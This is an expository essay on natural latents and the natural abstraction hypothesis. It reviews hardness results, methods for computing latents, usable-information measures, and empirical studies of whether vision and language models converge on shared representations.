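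The information bottleneck is the problem of compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Brendan Mumey and Tomáš Gedeon showed in 2003 that finding the best way to sort a variable's values into a fixed number of groups for this purpose is NP-hard. In games, an abstraction merges similar situations or moves to give a program a smaller game to solve. Tuomas Sandholm and Satinder Singh showed in 2012 that choosing the best abstraction is NP-hard, even in two-player, one-step games where the program only merges moves.

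These results concern the worst case and the best possible answer, so they don't show that useful abstractions are usually hard to find. Poker programs have beaten professionals using abstractions based on rules of thumb. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that the factorization problem becomes easy if each value of the mediator has an observation that occurs only with that value. This condition is a weak form of redundancy, which suggests that the conditions for a natural latent may make abstractions easier to find as well as making translation possible.

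*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that are more troubling for a small agent, because they hold for typical data. The first, from Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet in 2013, is about detecting a small group of variables that move together among many that don't. Under a widely used assumption about hardness, every fast method needs more data than a slow one does. The second is a limit on memory that Ran Raz proved in 2018. It applies to alarms like the one above, except that any set of valves could matter, not just a set of ten. An agent that can store about 1,000 days of valve records, or a million bits, can work out which valves matter by solving equations. But if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of valves, the number of days of records it needs grows exponentially with the number of valves. The limit doesn't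 cover an agent that knows that only ten valves matter. About 100 days of records are then enough to single out the set, although an exhaustive search would have to check about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets.

### Does the theory meet Wentworth's own requirement?

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth wrote that a theory of abstraction could not rely on "oracles or non-constructive existence theorems or other such magic." He wanted the theory to be computable, and he asked for algorithms that could recognize mapmakers in the world.

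The August 2025 argument in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* did not meet this standard. In the comments, a co-author acknowledged that the step relying on a Pareto optimal latent was not constructive. He suggested starting with the resampled latent and improving it in a chosen direction until no further improvement was possible. The argument turned out to be invalid for a different reason, which this change would not have fixed.

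Lorell's 2026 proof shows that a good deterministic latent exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, and he has said he would still like a constructive proof. The result is constructive in a narrow sense. If both observables have finitely many values, there are only finitely many functions of them to consider, apart from relabeling. A computer could calculate the total error of each function and keep the one with the lowest, which must satisfy the theorem.

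For two observables with three values each, this means checking 21,147 functions. With four values each, the number is about 10 billion, and with five, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The search also needs the exact joint probabilities, which a real agent has to estimate. So the new theorem doesn't require an oracle, but the only method it directly provides is impractical for anything as large as a depot's sheet.

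### What can the published methods find?

The simplest place to start is Wentworth and Lorell's test for stochastic natural latents, which looks for three variables that each mediate between the other two. The observed variables serve as candidate latents, so no one has to invent one first. A collection of 1,000 records contains about 166 million sets of three, which a computer can check if each record has only a few possible values.

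The test would succeed on sheets from three depots that all name the same station, because any one sheet explains why the other two agree. It works less well when each source holds only part of the evidence. Suppose a crew has three logs of the same valve, each wrong 10% of the time. After the crew reads one log, the other two still share about 0.09 bits of information, so no single log fully mediates between the other two, even though one valve explains all three. Groups of ten logs would come much closer to passing, but the agent would then have to work out which logs to group.

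*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a general method for calculating a natural latent of three or more observables. It redraws each observable from its probability distribution given all the others, and uses the set of redrawn values as the latent. If the observables share a natural latent, the redrawn values keep the information about it and replace everything else with fresh noise. For example, with three batches of 500 rolls of the same die, the method redraws each batch using the die's bias as estimated from the other two.

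The post proves that the result is competitively optimal, meaning that if any latent satisfies the natural latent conditions to within small errors, the redrawn values satisfy them to within a fixed multiple of those errors. A poor result therefore shows that no very good natural latent exists. The guarantee can't extend to two observables, because redrawing one alarm from the other is what inflated the errors in the flood example.

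The post tests the method on 24 measurements of a hidden quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Error, in bits | Hidden quantity | Redrawn values |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence left between the measurements | About 0 | 0.001 |
| Information about the latent missing from one chosen measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
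| Information about the latent missing when one measurement is left out | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The redrawn values do about as well as the hidden quantity, but neither is a good natural latent over single measurements, because a single measurement gives too little information. The bounds imply that no latent for this system can have both mediation and redundancy errors below about 0.13 bits.

This test used a simple system whose probabilities are known exactly. In a large model, even sampling one variable given all the others can be infeasible. For example, if three depots scrambled the same secret, the method would have to reproduce each sheet from the other two, the calculation the scrambling was meant to prevent.

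A commenter asked how to find natural latents inside a large language model such as Llama. An author replied that people would typically find a candidate by any method they liked and then check whether it met the conditions. He had once expected calculations like resampling to be the main approach, but now thought they were mostly useful for showing that no better candidate exists. He added that how to carry out the checks in a complex model was a big open question.

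### Would learners find natural latents anyway?

An agent may not need a special algorithm for finding natural abstractions if ordinary learning finds them anyway. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for why it would. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to use the smallest mediator, and a system that has to keep working when individual inputs fail should favor information that appears in many of them.

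The bandwidth argument works well for the depots. Suppose the first depot radios a message to help the second predict its own sheet. The shortest message that keeps all the information useful for that prediction is the station's name, and any longer message that keeps it all must determine the name. But a shortest message exists even when there is no natural latent. For the valve and its noisy log, the shortest message is the valve's full state, and the log leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that state. Limited bandwidth therefore favors the smallest sufficient summary, which is a natural latent only in some worlds.

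Robustness also favors something slightly weaker than a redund. A crew that takes a majority vote among eleven noisy readings can do without any one of them, although no single reading determines the valve's state.

Neither pressure helps a learner that can't benefit from the latent. If the first depot sent its scrambled sheet by radio, the second depot would predict no better without the key. The pressure to save bandwidth would then favor sending nothing, even though the sheets share 2,000 bits.

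The training procedure can also favor some representations over others that fit equally well. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about deep linear networks, which are simplified neural networks whose layers only multiply and add. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training by small noisy adjustments, brings two such networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. Most of the equally good solutions do not have this property. The result is encouraging, although the proof also suggests at least six ways it can fail. A linear network also couldn't unscramble the depots' secret, because the scrambling isn't linear.

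### Measuring the information an agent can use

Ordinary mutual information counts the 2,000 bits shared by the scrambled sheets whether or not anyone can use them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses a similar example, in which an army intercepts encrypted messages that contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans. It proposes a measure called V-information, where V is the set of prediction rules that the agent can use. The agent's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is its average error under the best rule in V:

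H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log₂ f(Y|X)], over all rules f in V

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only feasible rules, an agent can get full information about each scrambled sheet from the secret, but almost none about the secret from a sheet, so usable information depends on direction. Processing such as decryption can also increase usable information, which the data processing inequality behind the Telephone Theorem rules out for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure observer-relative for this reason.

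V-information limits how long an agent spends using a rule, but not how long it spends finding one. Finzi and colleagues object to this, and propose a measure in which one time limit T covers both. Among all programs that can run within the limit, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. For the program that minimizes their sum, they call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an agent can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. The output of a good random number generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although a short program produced it.

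They also prove that the order of prediction matters. Suppose X is a random string of n bits and Y is a one-way permutation of it. In ordinary information theory, the total entropy is the same whether you predict X and then Y or Y and then X. For an agent limited to polynomial time, the total is higher in the second order, by an amount that grows faster than any multiple of log n. This is only a lower bound on the difference, but it shows that the usual rules for adding entropies fail for bounded agents.

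Limited computation can also give an agent reason to learn more abstractions. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how a row of cells changes step by step under a simple rule called rule 54. A network with enough computation could apply the rule repeatedly, which requires only a short program. For networks with less computation, predicting the outcome directly worked better, probably because they learned about moving patterns called gliders and what happens when they collide. The programs these networks learned were longer and contained more structure than the rule that produced the data. An embedded agent may need concepts that an observer with unlimited computation could do without.

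### Natural latents for bounded agents

Finzi and colleagues mention that future work could develop a version of sufficient statistics that takes computation into account. V-information already lets us partly restate the definition of natural latents in this way. We can call R a usable redund if the agent can compute it from either observable, X₁ or X₂. We can call M a usable mediator if, once the agent has M, reading X₁ improves its predictions of X₂ by at most ε bits, and vice versa.

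A version of the central theorem follows if the agent can also do some simple bookkeeping. Suppose it has predicted X₂ from M. If it then reads X₁, it can compute R, discard every prediction for X₂ that doesn't match R, and rescale the rest. On average this improves its predictions by

E[−log₂ Q(R|M)]

where Q(R|M) is the total probability that its original predictions gave to the correct value of R. Since M is a usable mediator, the improvement is at most ε. The agent's predictions from M must therefore have already favored the correct value, and H_V(R|M) ≤ ε.

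The argument requires the agent to sum probabilities over many possible values of X₂. The agent can estimate these sums by sampling from its own predictions if R has only a few values, but they may be infeasible if R is a long string, in which case the argument fails.

The restated theorem gives sensible results for the scrambled sheets. For the crew, neither sheet helps to predict the other, so a constant is a natural latent over the two sheets. For someone with the key, a copy of the first sheet is a natural latent. The theorem guarantees translation only between agents whose rules can carry out the same steps. Two agents could study the same sheets for years and still have different natural latents because only one of them knows the key.

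## Do different minds converge on the same abstractions?

Agents that study the same records can end up with different latents if only one of them can unscramble the records. The convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is the empirical claim that real learners tend to end up with the same latents. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from neural networks, because researchers can read and compare their internal states.

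### What would count as evidence?

Suppose Alice and Bob have different kinds of brain and different goals, and learned from different records. If each of Alice's latents were still a function of Bob's, and each of Bob's a function of hers, that would be strong evidence of convergence. Someone building a multi-level model would want this to hold at several levels, so that Alice and Bob agreed about districts and hospitals as well as pipes.

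Two complete copies of the same records also determine each other, but that isn't evidence of shared concepts. The latents must therefore be much smaller than the data, or the map between the latents must be simple. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that even a linear match can become trivial on a finite sample if it is defined loosely enough. Suppose a network describes each of 1,000 pictures with 2,000 numbers. Unless some of these descriptions are exact linear combinations of others, a linear map can turn them into any other 1,000 descriptions, including random ones, so a researcher has to test the map on new pictures. Requiring every distance between descriptions to match exactly is too strict, because networks of different widths generally can't achieve it.

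Most studies measure something weaker than a function between latents. They check whether two networks place the same inputs close together.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

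A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each item's nearest neighbors in both spaces and calculated the share of neighbors that the two sets had in common. With ten neighbors and about 1,000 items, identical arrangements of points score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. The models that did well on many tasks represented images similarly, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors on average. Huh and colleagues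 left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions. They also proved that convergence occurs in an idealized world. In this world, a learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell which pairs occurred close together in time. The best similarity score for observations a and b is, up to a constant,

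log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If floods and bridge closures occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The same events have the same probabilities of occurring together whether they are photographed or reported in writing, so a learner that sees only photographs and one that sees only reports arrive at the same scores.

The proof assumes that both learners have the same kind of objective and that photographs and reports are both complete. In practice, a photograph doesn't show that the council has postponed a repair, and a report doesn't give the color of every brick. Huh and colleagues expect the information that two inputs share to limit how closely their representations can agree. A natural latent requires less agreement, since the two depots' sheets could differ about the vans and still have the station in common.

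These experiments test convergence. They don't test whether small summaries exist, and because they use one size of neighborhood, they don't separate levels.

### How much of the agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by accident. First, many similarity measures rise when a network uses more numbers to represent each item. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400.

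To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to pair each picture with a random one, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold t that scores from shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time. A real score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

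*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is both global and sensitive to distances. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. More capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction for chance.

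When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend weakened. But their requirement was strict. Even at the setting they call moderate, a link whose length differs by 1% between two models counts for only 0.37 of an exact match, and a 10% difference counts for less than 0.0001. The models could therefore still roughly agree about distances.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found problems with both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. About 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the tree mostly repeats a local measure.

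Shi and colleagues also showed that correcting for chance can itself remove a trend. When a search covers every layer, one layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for all of them. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned an upward CKA trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not change the trend's direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of items.

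### Coarse and fine agreement

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing levels. Like Huh and colleagues, they started with 1,024 pictures and captions, but they looked for each item's neighbors in much larger collections.

| Items searched | Neighbors compared | Overlap between vision and language | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
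| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car, but in a large one the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number, the overlap between the two models' neighbors stayed about the same as the collection grew.

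The scores can fall without the models disagreeing more. Suppose Alice and Bob each mark the positions of houses along a road, with independent errors of about ten meters. Their maps will agree about which houses are neighbors if the houses are 200 meters apart, but will often disagree if the houses are two meters apart, even though the maps are just as accurate. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale.

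Koepke and colleagues reply, reasonably, that identical representations would agree at every scale. Two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. So networks with the same kind of input can agree on fine details, while agreement between vision and language models is mostly coarse.

A more direct comparison of levels used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by people into 1,000 categories. It ranked the distances between pictures in a vision model and between descriptions of the same pictures in a language model, then correlated the two rankings. When each category was represented by its average, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 correlation between the least similar vision models. For individual pictures, agreement between vision and language was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Longer descriptions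 increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. However, they also found that within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of that between vision models, so in relative terms it was about as strong as agreement between categories. The evidence for a shared coarse level is fairly good, but how much the fine levels differ depends on the measure.

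They also checked whether stronger language models keep moving closer to vision models. Among the 55 language models, those stronger than any Huh and colleagues had tested did not follow the earlier trend on reasoning tests. The old trend line predicted their scores worse than their average did. The trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction and common sense.

Of the studies described here, this one most directly tests convergence at more than one level. But people chose the ImageNet categories, so the experiment shows that both kinds of model reflect a human level of description. It doesn't show that either would have found that level without human guidance.

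### Translation without matching texts

Even if Alice and Bob have matching concepts, someone still has to work out which ones match. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search programs use to represent what a passage means. Different models usually give the same passage unrelated numbers, but the paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any passages that both models have processed.

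Vec2vec converts embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. During training, separate networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec adjusts its translations until they can't. A translated embedding might look real but represent the wrong passage, so the training adds three requirements. Converting an embedding into the shared space and straight back must return the original, and so must translating it into the other model's embeddings and back. Passages that were similar before translation must also remain similar afterward. In a test on one pair of models, removing any of several components reduced correct matches from 91% to zero.

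The table gives the percentage of translations that were closer to the correct embedding than to any other. There were about 8,000 candidates, or 800 for the tweets. Vec2vec had trained only on questions and answers from Wikipedia.

| Models | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
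| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last pair is an easy case because both models build on an earlier model called BERT, and their embeddings of the Wikipedia texts already match without translation. The other results are more impressive because they provide a function, which can be found from examples, that maps one model's representation to another's. Given a million embeddings from one model, vec2vec got 81% right with 50,000 from the other, but only 1% with 10,000. Unlike the scrambled sheets, these representations share enough visible structure that the translator doesn't need a key.

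Jha and colleagues call this compelling evidence of a universal structure in text models. The sharp drop on medical records suggests that the translator learned to match familiar subjects, not every subject the models can represent. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, correct matches ranged from almost none to 72%.

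Vec2vec tests convergence only among text models with similar objectives. It also works at only one level, the meaning of a whole passage, and doesn't identify separate latents for the people, places and events in that passage.

### One network, several sets of features

To test whether two networks share particular latents, researchers must first find those latents in each network. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Kirchner used to test condensation. The list of features it can use is called a dictionary, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features.

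Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, all for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small.

If each feature in a small dictionary simply split into more specific features in a larger one, the dictionaries would form levels. This sometimes happens. In earlier work, a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

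But when Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved its description of the network's activity because they contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made the description worse because they repeated what was already there, though they could replace similar features in the smaller dictionary. A small dictionary therefore leaves out some subjects, rather than just covering the same ones as a large dictionary in less detail.

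Features can also combine. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and need only one to describe the same square. The training penalizes using many features at once, so it favors the nine combinations. A blue square belongs under both "blue" and "square," so these features don't form a tree, just as the northwest block belongs to both a main and a cable. In GPT-2, a second autoencoder broke down a feature for "Einstein" into features including "scientist," "Germany" and "famous person."

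This is consistent with the theory of natural latents. If the nine combinations are equally likely, either dictionary gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits about a colored shape, and each description determines the other. Under the uniqueness theorem, the two descriptions are the same latent with different labels, so the theorem doesn't explain why people have separate words for blue and square.

This study tests, at several levels of detail, whether each network has one fixed list of features, as researchers would like to assume when they compare minds. The answer appears to be no, at least with this tool. The study doesn't test whether different minds converge, because all the dictionaries describe one network.

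### Networks and people

Testing the human-compatibility part of the hypothesis requires comparing networks with people. Huh and colleagues review studies that found similarities between networks and the brain, and between networks' and people's judgments of which pictures are alike. They also report that language models trained only on text arrange color words much as people perceive the colors, and that arranging colors by which ones occur together in photographs gives roughly the same result.

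*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the platonic hypothesis. Language models should resemble brain activity more closely if they are larger, trained on more kinds of tasks, or trained on more than one kind of input. These predictions test human-compatibility, but none distinguishes between levels of abstraction. A closer overall match with brain activity would not show which concepts the model and the brain share.

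People also wrote the text that language models learn from, so a model might come to resemble human brains by learning to imitate human writing, even if the world favored no particular concepts. The colors in photographs are better evidence in this respect, although people design cameras to suit human eyes.

### What capable agents must share

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent capable of achieving a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

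The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with a fixed probability P. A goal can involve up to n steps in sequence, and can let the agent choose between two sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can recover P by giving the agent choices. Suppose we ask the crew to turn a valve 100 times. With its first action, the crew must choose whether the valve will stick at most k times or more than k times, and it succeeds if its choice turns out to be right. A capable crew will usually choose the more likely outcome. If it changes its choice when k is around 10, it must in effect know that the valve sticks about 10% of the time.

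Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045 when n = 101 and at most about 0.0045 when n = 10,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if the agent often fails. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have one, because its choices may not usefully limit the probabilities.

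The theorem implies that if Alice and Bob are both capable enough in the same environment, they must know nearly the same transition probabilities, even if they learned in completely different ways. This is close to one of the translation theorem's assumptions, that they agree about the observables.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as the probabilities of moving between states, not as the agent's internal representation of a state, so their result doesn't show that Alice and Bob share latents. The states are fixed in advance and fully visible, so the agent has nothing hidden to explain. Alice could make her choices by thinking about pumping stations while Bob thinks about duty rosters, and an observer would recover the same probabilities from both.

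The agreement can also be poor for rare events. If a valve bursts one time in 1,000, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times the true probability. The theorem covers just one level. It would apply to the street map only if the streets' future could be predicted from the streets alone, without any information about the pipes. Rosas and colleagues studied this closure condition.

### A shared world or shared data?

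Almost all the networks in these comparisons learned from pictures and text that people made. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, and they build instruments to measure what they consider important. Adding satellite images and medical scans would cover more of the world, but people would still have chosen what to measure. The networks might therefore be similar because their training data is similar, and the world might allow many other sets of concepts.

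Networks also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favor designs suited to the available chips and often try to build systems that reason like people. Both habits could make networks converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers evidence for this explanation. In language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Training made the models less alike, and the paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. It also found that similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

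Shared architecture probably explains less of the similarity than these numbers suggest. Two untrained networks that read the same passages will tend to place passages that share words close together, so the networks' similarity may come directly from the input. Shared input can't explain the agreement between vision and language models, because vision models receive pixels rather than words.

Shared data is harder to rule out as a cause of convergence. The best argument against it is that a photograph of a hospital and a sentence about it have little in common besides the hospital. If models trained on pictures and models trained on sentences both separate hospitals from bridges, a plausible cause is that hospitals and bridges really differ. Some convergence also occurs without human data. The first layers of vision networks learn to detect edges in much the same way as animal visual systems,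 which evolved long before photographs existed.

But edges are among the simplest features of an image, so they are weak evidence about concepts like "hospital." People who already had human concepts chose the caption for each photograph, so they are another common cause of the pictures and captions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations align as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what they are aligning with.

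The two explanations make different predictions about a learner with non-human senses and its own goals, such as a robot that explores a city's pipes by sound. The robot should learn some of the same abstractions as people if the world favors those abstractions, but it may not if the agreement comes from human data. Huh and colleagues say that robotics has not yet shown as much convergence as vision and language. Models that predict the effects of actions are the most relevant to an embedded agent, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among them as largely unexplored.

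### Testing for natural latents directly

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, along with successful attempts to merge parts of different networks, as signs that modern networks largely converge on common representations. But no published study appears to have directly tested whether two trained networks share a natural latent.

Neighbor overlap can't replace such a test, because it can be low even when two models share a latent perfectly. Suppose two models sort 15 million pictures into the same 1,000 equal categories but arrange the 15,000 pictures in each category independently. The overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbors in the two models would be about 10/15,000 = 0.0007, less than a tenth of what Koepke and colleagues measured. The models would still agree perfectly on the category, which contains about 10 bits of information.

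To test convergence directly, a researcher could treat the paragraphs of a report as observables and look in one network for an approximate natural latent over them. If a second network meets the assumptions of the translation theorem, its latents should nearly determine the first network's latent. The researcher could check this on new reports, then repeat the test with sentences or whole reports as observables to see whether the match holds at other levels.

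Researchers don't yet know how to check the natural latent conditions in a complex model. The researcher would also need to know whether the second network uses the latent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure doesn't by itself show that two systems represent the same thing, and that researchers have to study how a representation functions in the system as a whole. For example, the researcher could change the latent for "hospital" in each network and see whether both networks' predictions about ambulances change.
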